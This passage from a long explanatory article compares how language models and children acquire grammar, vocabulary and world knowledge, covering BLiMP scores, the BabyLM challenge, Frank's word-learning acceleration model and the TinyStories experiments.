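This is good evidence that ranking two sentences and judging one are different abilities, but weaker evidence that the chatbots lacked grammatical knowledge. The researchers chose constructions that earlier models had done poorly on, and people got about a quarter of the answers wrong too. A chatbot's answer also depends on how it interprets the question and on any tendency to say yes. These results from 2023 chatbots don't show what current ones can do.

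There is also an argument for using pairs. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), Hu and colleagues argue that a sentence's probability depends mainly on its meaning, and that comparing paired sentences largely cancels out this effect. BLiMP can therefore still show which models know more grammar, even if it overstates how much every model knows.

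The comparison with people is more open to question. The human score of 88.6% is for individuals, who make occasional mistakes. Bazin and colleagues suggest that the combined judgement of BLiMP's 20 human raters, which was right about 96% of the time, may be a fairer standard. By that standard, the best 100-million-word model was 16 points behind people instead of 9.

A further objection is that more text doesn't improve performance on every construction. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, gave the same MiniBERTas the SyntaxGym grammar tests. The 1-billion-word models did best on only three of the six kinds of construction. The models trained on 10 million and 100 million words did clearly better on one of the other three, which tests whether a model predicts a second clause after an opening like "Because the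 students did not like the material".

Models trained on the same amount of text also differed widely. One 100-million-word model had a higher average score than all three 1-billion-word models, while another 100-million-word model scored 15 points below it. With this much variation and only three models for each amount of text, small differences between groups may be due to chance or to the training settings.

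The scoring method may have added to the confusion, because Pérez-Mayos and colleagues made these gap-filling models predict sentences from left to right, which the models had not been trained to do. When the researchers instead tried to reconstruct each sentence's structure from the models' internal activity, the share of links between words that they recovered correctly rose with every increase in text, from 56% at 1 million words to 61%, 69% and then 74% at 1 billion. Although more text didn't raise every score, the 1-billion-word models were also the least affected by extra phrases inserted into the test sentences.

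### The same pattern in models that predict the next token

Most current language models predict the next token instead of filling gaps, but their grammar scores level off in a similar way. Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 scored 74.8% on BLiMP after training on 100 million tokens and 80.1% on 10 billion. Llama-3, which has over 500 times as many parameters and trained on at least 1,500 times as much text, scored 84.2%. In *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian version of the test, small models' scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the training text grew by the same factor. The scores still rose with more text when the researchers held the number of training steps constant, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gains.

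Checkpoints of OLMo 2 also show grammar levelling off before other abilities. In *CxMP* (2026), the model reached about 80% on BLiMP by 50 billion tokens and gained only a point or two afterwards, while its scores on the meanings of constructions kept rising until the end of training. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion to do consistently better than chance on stories in which a character believes something false.

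For facts, the closest comparison varies the size of the model instead of the amount of text. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) tested 23 next-token models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. On its fitted lines, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 14 points higher on recalling facts and about 7 points higher on language. The comparison is only approximate, because the language score combines BLiMP with tests of word meaning and inference, and the models also differ in their training text.

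Frequency probably isn't the only reason grammar comes first. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested models on both the grammar and the meaning of phrases such as "let alone". "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. They checked whether models assigned that conclusion a higher probability after this sentence than after the same sentence with "or" in place of "let alone".

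Models learned the grammar of these phrases early, around when their BLiMP scores levelled off. They learned the meaning much later, as their general world knowledge improved. Models trained on only as much text as a child hears failed every test of meaning. A model encounters the grammar and the meaning of "let alone" in the same sentences, so how often the phrase appears can't by itself explain the delay. A model may first need to know that huge rocks are heavier than tiny ones before such sentences can teach it what "let alone" means.

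## Children and models given the same amount of language

Babies start to babble syllables such as "ba-ba-ba" at around six months, and most say a first word at about twelve. Between eighteen months and two years they begin to combine two words, as in "more juice". Three-year-olds talk in short sentences, and by four or five most children can ask questions and use relative clauses ("the dog that ate my shoe") with few mistakes. These ages vary widely from child to child. Babies also understand words before they say them, sometimes by months.

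Children do all this with far less language than a language model gets. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) estimates that children hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with 30 to 40 million as a rough upper limit by the age of three. The average from recordings of 42 children is 1,537 words an hour, or about 561,000 a month if a child is awake for twelve hours a day. At that rate, a child hears 20 million words by the age of three and 88 million by thirteen. OLMo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 trillion words, which would take the same child more than 600,000 years to hear.

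In the MiniBERTa experiment, a model learned most of the grammar tested from 100 million words. Researchers have since tried to find out how much more a model can learn from that amount, and whether it learns at all like a child.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, held in 2023, which drew more than 30 entries. The organisers wanted to find training methods that need less text and to produce models that could be compared with children.

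The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge supply a collection of text, though teams may use their own. The supplied collection contains about 29 million words of recorded talk with young children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia and 9 million of other conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

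The first two BabyLM rounds set no limit on how many times a model could go over its text. In 2024, entries that used more computing power tended to score higher, partly because they made more passes, but no child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Since 2025, models have been limited to ten passes. The 2026 round, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), keeps that limit and adds a division for models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese together. The text for that division comes from a collection described in *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025). The collection covers 45 languages, but only nine have the equivalent of 100 million English words.

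Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, scored 81% on the grammar test BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-BERT learns both by filling gaps and by predicting the next token. The 86% score is about the same as RoBERTa's, which trained on 30 billion words, and within three points of the score for individual people. The best MiniBERTa trained on 100 million words scored six points lower, so better training raised the score roughly as much as 300 times more text did.

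But GPT-BERT's training text was not much like the language a child hears. Only a third came from the BabyLM collection, a third from educational web pages, and a third from Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a much larger language model. Speech to children made up about 10% of the total. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include several of the organisers, conclude that a human-sized amount of text can teach a model robust grammar, but not yet through mechanisms like a child's.

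### Grammar scores beside world knowledge

BabyLM also tests its models on EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), which covers everyday knowledge about objects, space and people. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, the model should give a higher probability to the piano being on Ali's right than on Ali's left. As in BLiMP, the model chooses between two possibilities, so guessing scores 50%.

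*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) compares several models on both tests. The table shows their results in per cent, along with scores on COMPS, which tests whether a model knows the properties of things and extends them to invented things of the same kind. Guessing scores 50% on COMPS too. AMLM won the 10-million-word division in 2025, and Gülbahar and colleagues designed RecursiveGPT.

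| Model | Training words | Grammar (BLiMP) | World knowledge (EWoK) | Properties (COMPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 71.7 | 49.5 | 52.8 |
| AMLM | 10 million | 71.4 | 51.0 | 54.2 |
| RecursiveGPT | 10 million | 72.2 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 79.3 | 52.3 | 58.3 |
| RecursiveGPT-Large | 100 million | 80.7 | 55.0 | 60.3 |

GPT-BERT's grammar scores are lower here than in 2024 because this version kept to the ten-pass limit, trained only on the BabyLM text and had to predict sentences from left to right. The scores are still typical of recent entries. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the competition's leaderboard on 6 May 2026 was 80.75%, from an entry in the 100-million-word division.

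With 10 million words of training text, all three models scored more than 20 points above guessing on grammar but within two points of guessing on world knowledge. Training on ten times as much text raised GPT-BERT's grammar score by 7.6 points and its world-knowledge score by 2.8. The best model in the table was only five points above guessing on EWoK, the world-knowledge test. The test format can't explain the gap, since EWoK and the grammar test, BLiMP, both offer two options.

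Unlike a test of facts such as birthplaces, though, EWoK may give a model a low score because its reasoning is weak. To get the piano question right, a model has to know what turning left means and keep track of where everything is. Gülbahar and colleagues also regard EWoK as noisier than BLiMP. A child can learn where a piano ends up after a left turn by making the turn. People seldom write such things down, so 100 million words may contain few sentences that would teach them.

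Gülbahar and colleagues also varied model size while keeping the text the same. They trained ordinary Transformers with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words. Grammar scores improved with size at first and then levelled off, and with the least text the largest models did worse because they fitted their training sentences too closely. COMPS scores kept improving with size when the models had 50 million words or more. The researchers suggest that extra parameters gave the models more room to store links between things and their properties.

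RecursiveGPT runs each token through the same layer many times, so it can do a lot of computation with few parameters. A version with 124 million parameters slightly outscored the 1.2-billion-parameter Transformer on grammar (80.1% against 79.7%) but scored lower on COMPS (58.7% against 60.7%). The two-point difference on COMPS is small, even averaged over three runs, but it fits the general pattern.

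*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Chinese version of the competition, in which the training text did contain the knowledge tested. Eighteen teams trained models on up to 102 million words. One set of tests covered language understanding, including grammatical minimal pairs. Another covered facts about written characters, such as which characters sound alike and which component forms the outside of a character.

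The organisers' own small models scored between 54% and 58% on language and between 51% and 52% on characters, where guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-0.6B, a larger model trained on far more text, scored 58% on language and 61% on characters. The extra text and size barely changed the best language score but added about nine points on characters.

The winning team's training data included nearly 7 million words of statements about how characters sound and how they are built. Its model, with 104 million parameters, scored 92% on characters and 60% on language. A small model could therefore store these facts when its training data included them. The model did well even on pairs of matching sounds that the added text had not listed, probably because it could infer them from the pronunciation of each character. Its accuracy on the structure of a character depended much more on whether the added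 text had covered that character.

### Have these models learned a child's grammar?

Some psychologists and philosophers have used language models to challenge the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences children hear are consistent with many possible grammars, yet children all arrive at much the same one. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language. A neural network has no such constraints built in, so one that learned the same grammar from the same input would be strong evidence against his argument.

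Bazin and colleagues argue that no model has done this yet. BLiMP mostly tests constructions that turn up in any large body of text, whereas Chomsky's argument concerns sentences that children rarely hear. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and ask "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" A learner who had heard only questions like "Is the boy happy?" might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is", and say "Is the boy who smiling is happy?"

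Several studies suggest that children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, when by Bazin and colleagues' estimate they have heard about 50 million words. In one experiment that Bazin and colleagues review, networks trained on children's conversations did not reliably follow the correct rule. In another, GPT-2 models trained on 10 million words averaged 65% on a set of minimal pairs built around such constructions. They did little better than guessing on the questions, and training on 50 million words didn't help.

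These failures show that GPT-2 models trained on about as many words as a five-year-old has heard still lack some of the grammar that the child has. They don't show that Chomsky was right. Bazin and colleagues say the results neither prove nor disprove the need for inborn constraints, because a different network might succeed where these failed.

Bazin and colleagues also give a reason for caution about the phrase "the same amount of language": a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words processes a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of the first two rounds argued that people can keep learning from their memories of what they heard, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for treating that as equivalent to repeated passes.

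### Why a three-year-old needs fewer examples than a toddler

A score at the end of training doesn't show whether learning sped up or slowed down. Frank studied this using vocabulary, because parents around the world have recorded which words their children say.

His starting point is a simple picture of word learning. Each word is a bucket, and each time a child hears the word, a drop falls in. When the bucket is full, the child can say the word. If every drop were the same size, a word would take as many repetitions at three as at one. But a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank's model lets the drops grow:

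$$P = \frac{e^{\theta - \delta}}{1 + e^{\theta - \delta}}, \qquad \theta = \xi + \kappa \log\frac{t}{18} + \log H$$

*P* is the probability that a child aged *t* months says a particular word, *δ* is the word's difficulty and *θ* is the child's ability. Ability depends on how efficiently the child learns (*ξ*), the number of waking hours in a month (*H*, the same for everyone) and the acceleration exponent *κ*. The 18 is a reference age in months.

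The formula can be written in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. These odds are proportional to *t* raised to the power *κ*. Frank assumes that children hear language at a steady rate, and recordings from four other studies showed no significant change in that rate with age, so *t* also stands for the total amount of language heard. If *κ* is 1, the drops stay the same size, and a child who has heard twice as much language has twice the odds of saying the word.

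Suppose an 18-month-old has a 10% chance of saying "spoon", which is odds of 1 to 9. By 24 months the child has heard a third more language. With *κ* at 1, the odds rise by a third and the chance becomes 13%. With *κ* at 11.5, the odds rise by a factor of (4/3)^11.5, or about 27, and the chance becomes 75%.

Frank fitted the model to records of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old. Three of the five datasets were American, one was Norwegian and one Japanese. Parents had filled in a standard checklist of words at least three times for each child. The average exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the datasets, and the fitted exponent was above 1 for 99.5% of children. When Frank fixed the exponent at 1, the model predicted that children would learn some of the checklist words at age 21.

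Allowing for acceleration also improved the model's predictions of checklists it had not been fitted to. With five earlier checklists available, the prediction of the next one improved for 92% of 371 Norwegian children. The model was much worse at measuring how fast any one child was accelerating, because that takes more checklists than most parents fill in.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, on 24 million words of recorded conversations with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The loss on each of 609 words from the checklist fell along an S-shaped curve. When the steepness of each curve was converted to the same scale as *κ*, the values clustered around 1.

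Each of these models made repeated passes over its text, which might have hidden any acceleration. So Frank trained another 180 models, ten on each of 18 amounts of text from half a million to 24 million words, and compared the finished models. They showed no acceleration either. The method of fitting the curves also does not explain the difference between children and models. When Frank applied the method he had used for the models to the children's records, the typical exponent was about 8 in one English dataset and 10 in another. Averaging over many children flattens the curve, so these figures are probably too low.

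The models' average loss on the checklist words followed the same kind of formula as Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the loss that more text could still remove. This fraction was the same from half a million to a million words as from 12 million to 24 million. In the children, the corresponding fraction grew with age.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. The checklists record what parents notice, and Frank points out that they partly reflect how much a child talks overall. When a child starts speaking more clearly, parents may report words the child learned months earlier. Saying a word is also a different skill from predicting one. The evidence for acceleration comes from a statistical fit, and Frank didn't test whether changing how children learn would change the exponent.

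It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond small models and common words, though there is a parallel with facts. In Chang, Park and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, later checkpoints of the larger OLMo model gained no more from each exposure than earlier ones. If this holds for models generally, they need as many mentions to learn a rare fact late in training as near the start.

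### Which skills and words come first

Children and models learn some language skills in the same order. In *Language Acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 GPT-2 models and gave them 96 tests of grammar and meaning throughout training. They compared the results with the speech of 54 children aged between 18 months and six years. The models acquired skills in a consistent order, but only some of the stages matched the children's. The stages also overlapped, since even the skills that the models mastered last had been improving from the first steps of training.

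Children and models differ much more in the order in which they learn individual words. Word frequency largely determined when Chang and Bergen's models learned a word, but Frank notes that it explains only a modest part of the differences in when children learn words. Toddlers hear "the" constantly, but their first words tend to be names for people and things, such as "mama" and "ball".

Chang and Bergen found that a word's concreteness, length and part of speech had very different effects on when children and models learned it. Both were slower to learn words that tend to occur in long sentences. The researchers took the differences as a sign that sight, touch and talking with people matter for children's word learning. BabyLM added this comparison of children and models to its tests in 2025, and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists it again for 2026.

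In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) compared how language models learn verb meanings with how they learn grammar. They trained GPT-2 models on four kinds of text: speech to children, conversation between adults, Wikipedia, and other written English, mostly books and periodicals. Each model made 20 passes over 10 million tokens.

The test of verb meaning compared a sentence with a copy in which the main verb was replaced by another of similar frequency. For example, a model had to give "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" a higher probability than the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". The grammar test used agreement between subjects and verbs, often with other words between them, as in "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys".

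On all four kinds of text, the models learned verb meaning before grammar. After a single pass over speech to children, they scored almost 80% on verb meaning and less than 60% on agreement. With written text, grammar scores largely caught up after the third pass, but with speech to children they stayed further behind until the end of training.

The verb test requires very little knowledge of the world, so this result need not contradict the finding that grammar comes before knowledge. A model can do well if it has learned that "sit" often appears near "stool". Padovani and colleagues' results support this reading. When they shuffled the words in every training sentence, the models trained on speech to children still scored about 80% on verbs, down from 93%. Knowing which verb fits a sentence is closer to what Mahowald and colleagues call formal competence than to knowing facts.

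The grammar test included some of the harder cases of agreement, and 10 million tokens is very early in the training of a large model. Pythia's grammar scores levelled off only at around 4 billion tokens. The results still suggest that models learn which words go together before they learn to make distant words agree.

The shuffling did some damage, which Padovani and colleagues take as evidence that models use word order to learn what verbs mean. Children seem to do something similar. In "the duck is gorping the rabbit", the word order suggests to a child that "gorping" is something one animal does to another. Padovani and colleagues also tried swapping the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around a verb for others, which did less damage. But the swaps altered only 10% of the words in speech to children, whereas shuffling could disrupt every sentence, so the comparison can't establish how much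 more word order matters than which words surround a verb.

### What children have that the models lack

A child sees and touches the things that people talk about, takes part in conversations, asks questions and has a brain that is still growing. Any of these might explain why children can learn from so little language. Researchers have tested some of them, though usually in ways very unlike a child's experience.

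BabyLM tested perception by adding a division in which teams could train on pictures and captions as well as ordinary text. The organisers introduced it in the second round, described in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), and provided 2.9 million images. No entry beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025, and the organisers have since dropped the separate division. But a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for being handed a spoon by someone who says "spoon". Charpentier and colleagues mention that the division's design may also have contributed to these results. Sight can't be essential for grammar, because blind children learn to talk, but it might matter more for the kind of everyday knowledge that EWoK tests.

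The 2025 round tested interaction. In the organisers' example, a small model continued a passage, and a larger one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, corrected the continuation for grammar, coherence and relevance. The small model then trained on the corrected version and on the contrast between it and the original. Some entries beat this example, but none beat the best models trained on text alone. A child can point at an animal, ask what it is, and get the missing word when it is most useful, but the small model had no chance to ask about something it didn't know.

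Training on speech to children doesn't help models much, though the way adults talk to children may make language easier for them to learn. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Other experiments found an advantage for speech to children, but Padovani and colleagues report that it disappears when the test words are equally common in both kinds of text.

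Bazin and colleagues regard this as evidence that children and models learn differently, since a model that learned like a child should benefit from a child's input. But researchers disagree about how much this kind of speech matters to children, which weakens the argument. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people, adults seldom talk directly to young children.

Teams have also tried arranging the text from simple to complex, which was the most popular approach in the 2025 round. Fixed orderings based on sentence length or vocabulary have not consistently improved scores. Orderings that adapt to the model's progress have done better, though they have no obvious counterpart in a child's life. Frank adds that parents don't generally adjust their speech closely to a child's level, so the order of the input probably isn't what makes children's learning speed up.

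These experiments don't test the effect of maturation. Children's memory and speed at recognising words improve over the first three years, so an older child may get more out of each sentence. GPT-2 keeps the same structure and number of parameters throughout training. Frank's comparison is consistent with maturation as the explanation, but it can't separate it from practice, because children get older and hear more language at the same time.

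The remaining possibility is that children learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" and "spoon" and hears "pass me the whisk" can look at the table and guess that the unfamiliar object is the whisk. Large language models can do something similar when a new word is explained in their prompt, but only after a great deal of training. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test BabyLM models by giving them a few examples in a prompt, but found that 100 million words were too few for this to work reliably. Ten passes over that text come to about 1.3 billion tokens, about half of what a model needs before it begins to form induction heads, the mechanism it uses for copying.

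## Fluent models with a few million parameters: TinyStories

The smallest GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, does nearly as well as the largest at picking the grammatical sentence from a minimal pair. But when asked to continue a story, it tends to repeat itself or become incoherent within a few words. Eldan and Li (2023) considered two explanations in *TinyStories*. English may be too complicated for so small a model, or the model may be using up its parameters on the huge range of subjects in its training text, leaving too few for learning to write.

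To find out, they trained even smaller models on text with ordinary English grammar and a very small world: stories for three- and four-year-olds.

### The stories and the models

Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the stories. When asked repeatedly for a children's story, these models produce much the same one each time. Eldan and Li therefore compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words and included a random verb, noun and adjective from it in each request. They usually also requested features such as dialogue or a plot twist. One story had to include the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and have a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house before a thunderstorm brings the roof down on the decorations.

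Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) report in *Readability ≠ Learnability* that the resulting dataset has 4.9 million stories, or about 920 million tokens. They also counted some 64,000 different words, far more than 1,500. Many of these may be names and misspellings, but language models also have difficulty keeping to a young child's vocabulary. In *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023), none of 750 machine-written stories used only words that children know by age six.

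The models were Transformers of different widths and depths. Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally. Depth is the number of layers, and in each layer a token's numbers are updated using information from earlier tokens. The number of parameters is roughly

$$N \approx 12\,L\,d^2 + V\,d$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, here 10,000. Doubling the depth doubles the first term, while doubling the width quadruples it. Most of the published examples come from models with one to eight layers and between 1 million and 35 million parameters, each of which took at most 30 hours to train on a single graphics chip.

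Parameter counts vary with vocabulary size. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) puts the downloadable version of the 33-million-parameter model at 68 million parameters, because its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

### Marks out of ten

Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings, most of which stop in the middle of a sentence. Each model completed each opening ten times. Eldan and Li then gave GPT-4 each opening with its completion and told it that a student had written the completion. GPT-4 commented on the completion and scored it out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening.

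The table shows average marks for some of the models. The parameter counts for the TinyStories models come from the formula above. The last column is for models trained on a version of the stories with instructions, such as a plot summary to follow.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 12 layers | 1.2 million | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 | 4.34 |
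| Width 128, 2 layers | 1.7 million | 6.43 | 4.75 | 4.90 | 5.23 |
| Width 128, 4 layers | 2.1 million | 6.91 | 6.60 | 5.70 | 6.00 |
| Width 128, 12 layers | 3.6 million | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.02 | 6.94 |
| Width 256, 12 layers | 12 million | 7.80 | 8.38 | 6.66 | 7.68 |
| Width 768, 1 layer | 15 million | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 | 5.81 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 64 million | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 | 8.36 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 | – |
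| GPT-4 | not published | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 | 9.31 |

A model with about 2 million parameters beat GPT-2 large, which has more than 350 times as many, on all three story marks.

As training went on, grammar levelled off before consistency and creativity. The order is less clear across finished models of different sizes. GPT-4 gave its own stories only 8.75 for grammar, so Eldan and Li rescaled the scores in each category so that the worst model gets 0 and GPT-4 gets 1. On that scale, the narrowest 12-layer model scores 0.42 for grammar and 0.31 for consistency, but at a width of 256 both scores are 0.79. Two-layer models score higher for grammar than for consistency at every width above the smallest. Creativity never rises above 0.80, even in the largest models.

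Depth therefore seems to matter more for consistency than for grammar, and more still for following instructions. The one-layer model in the table has four times as many parameters as the 12-layer model of width 128, yet it scores about the same on grammar and consistency and more than a point lower on following instructions. With only one layer, a token can draw on earlier tokens only once, and no later layer can build on the result.

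### Asking for a dog

Eldan and Li also wrote 24 shorter prompts to test common facts, simple reasoning and keeping track of a story. In one of the reasoning prompts, Lily likes cats and dogs. She asks her mother for a dog, and her mother says no. The prompt breaks off at "so instead she asked". Three of the models continued:

- 2.5 million parameters: "her mom if she could have a dog."
- 33 million parameters, four layers: "her dad for a cat."
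- GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters: "her dad. They brought her a Chihuahua, and she took to them immediately."

The smallest model wrote a grammatical sentence, but in it Lily repeats the request her mother has just refused, so the word "instead" introduces no alternative. The 33-million-parameter model changed both the parent and the animal. GPT-2 XL made a reasonable start and used the name of a breed that few toddlers could name, but it did not keep a two-sentence story consistent. It gave Lily a dog anyway and referred to one Chihuahua as "them".

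One prompt isn't enough to rank the models, though. Another model had Lily ask her father for a dog, which is what many children would do. In a different prompt, Jack came home when his father was there but his mother was out. The 33-million-parameter model had him say hello to his mother, while the 2.5-million-parameter model correctly chose his father.

Larger models generally did better across the prompts. The models with 2.5 million and 8.3 million parameters answered yes when asked whether cows can fly, and those with 28 million and 33 million answered no. The narrowest model got none of the factual prompts right. A one-layer model of width 1,024 got some of them right but failed every test of keeping track of events in the story. When Alice had an apple and a carrot in her bag and gave the apple to Jack, this model wrote that she reached in again and took out the apple.

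Eldan and Li suggest that width matters more for facts and depth more for context. The claim is plausible but is based on a handful of prompts, which they graded themselves.

### Facts from outside the stories

The experiment shows fairly clearly that a few million parameters are enough for fluent English if the text describes a small enough world. It doesn't take much text either. In *BERTtime Stories* (2024), models trained on at most 100 million words of TinyStories wrote stories about as good and as varied as those of models trained on the whole collection.

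But the facts in these stories are ones a small child knows, such as that people wear coats in winter. One prompt tested a slightly harder fact, the language people speak in France. The 33-million-parameter model with four layers answered French, as did the 8.3-million-parameter model and GPT-2 XL. Two other models gave wrong answers that were just as fluent. The 28-million-parameter model wrote "They speak English", and the wide one-layer model wrote "It's called Spanish".

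Making a model larger doesn't supply facts missing from its training data. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens of web text, filtered to keep only what American children learn up to the fifth grade. The model correctly describes gravity as "the force that pulls everything down", but it describes Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, as "a cat with two faces".

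On science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the model's accuracy dropped sharply when the answer was beyond the fifth-grade curriculum. A model of the same size trained on unfiltered text did about equally well on both kinds of question. Li and colleagues also trained versions with 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger models scored higher on elementary-school mathematics, but size had almost no effect on eighth-grade problems. They did not repeat this comparison with factual questions, but size should help even less there, since a model can't work out an unfamiliar name.

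The TinyStories results also do not show that a small model could hold many real-world facts if its training text included them. That depends on how much information each parameter can store, which researchers have measured separately.

### Can GPT-4 mark its own pupils?

GPT-4 helped write the training stories and then graded the models trained on them, so it may have favoured its own style. It also missed some errors. A model with 28 million parameters wrote an ending in which Lily's family hides from a storm under a tree and is then suddenly "safe and warm inside their ancient house". GPT-4 gave it 7 for consistency. It criticised the ending for leaving out Lily's decorations, but did not mention the jump from the tree to the house.

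Later work gives some support to this kind of grading. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had Llama-3.1-70B mark the coherence of text written by 14 well-known models. The marks matched the researchers' ranking of the models' general ability better than a measure based on how predictable the text was. The researchers did not check the marks against people's judgements. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) found that language models give a sentence a lower probability when the story makes it incoherent. A grader may therefore detect a contradiction, but it won't necessarily lower the mark.

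Finke and colleagues found a similar pattern with another GPT-based grader. The 33-million-parameter TinyStories model came close to their own best model on grammar but trailed it by more on coherence, originality and overall quality.

The comparison with GPT-2 is harder to defend, because all the openings came from children's stories. The small models had trained only on such stories, while GPT-2 had trained on web pages about many subjects. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave similar small models openings from other kinds of text, the models' writing became substantially less coherent. The TinyStories models are better than GPT-2 at writing children's stories, but probably not at writing in general.

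### Copying words and copying plots

A small model could also seem fluent by copying its training stories. To check for this, Eldan and Li cut off 100 training stories after about 40% of their length and had the models finish them. They measured what share of the word pairs in each new ending also occurred in the original ending. For most stories the share was low. Most of the four- and five-word sequences in the new endings appeared nowhere in the training stories.

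They also searched the whole collection for the story closest to each ending. In their example, a boy annoys a girl by pointing a toy laser at her doll. The closest match, in which a boy annoys a girl with a toy horn while she plays with her doll, shared 29% of the ending's word pairs.

As this example shows, the word counts can't rule out that a model is following a familiar plot and changing the details. Eldan and Li acknowledge that they have no good way to measure this. The stories have many patterns a model could follow. Finke and colleagues found that 59% contain "once upon a time" and 28% contain "there was a little".

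Eldan and Li also ran a test that required more than copying. They trained a model on stories paired with either a summary or a list of words to use, but never both. Given both, the model could still write a story that followed the summary and used the listed words.

### Childlike or just repetitive?

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick argue that how well small models learn depends on how repetitive the text is. Many researchers had taken TinyStories as evidence that small models learn best from childlike language. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had Llama-3.1-8B write two collections of stories, each about a billion tokens long and with the same kinds of plot features. One was for five-year-olds, and the other was for college graduates and used vocabulary from the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance exam. By a standard formula, the children's stories were at a second-grade reading level and the adult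 ones at a ninth-grade level.

Models with up to 33 million parameters, not counting embeddings, learned to write the adult stories about as coherently as the children's stories. They learned faster from the adult stories. After one pass, a model scored above 85 out of 100 for coherence, while models trained on the children's stories started lower and took longer to catch up.

Models of the same size did much worse on web pages, even though the pages were about as hard to read as the adult stories. To measure variety, the researchers counted the different four-token sequences in each collection. The web pages had 574 million, compared with 161 million in the adult stories and 110 million in the children's stories.

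This is strong evidence that small models don't need childlike language, but weaker evidence that variety makes text hard to learn. Web pages differ from machine-written stories in many other ways, and they are less coherent. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick allowed for the gap in coherence by dividing the coherence of each model's output by that of its training text, but this correction can't remove every difference. Among the machine-written collections, the models learned the adult stories faster than the children's stories, even though the adult stories were more varied.

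Their conclusion is compatible with that of Eldan and Li, who had examined the breadth of the training text rather than its reading level. The gap between fluency and factual accuracy also appears in more adult subjects. Small models trained on machine-written history articles wrote coherent history, but the grader was instructed to assess structure and flow, so an article could score well even if all its dates were wrong.

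*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained models on a fixed amount of language from children's surroundings. When the data came from more children, the models were better at predicting child language in general, but their grammar scores did not clearly improve.

In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) used a language model to rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages in simpler English, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the original or the rewritten version. As the models got smaller, their predictions worsened more slowly on the simplified text. The rewriting also nearly halved the number of different words, so either simplicity or low variety could explain the result.

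The simplified text helped with grammar tests, while the original helped with world knowledge and keeping track of things in a story. Some of the difference in world knowledge may come from details that the rewriting removed. In one example, a writer sitting in an office regrets not objecting to someone's inappropriate comments, and the simplified version leaves out the office.

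## Why common patterns are learned before rare facts

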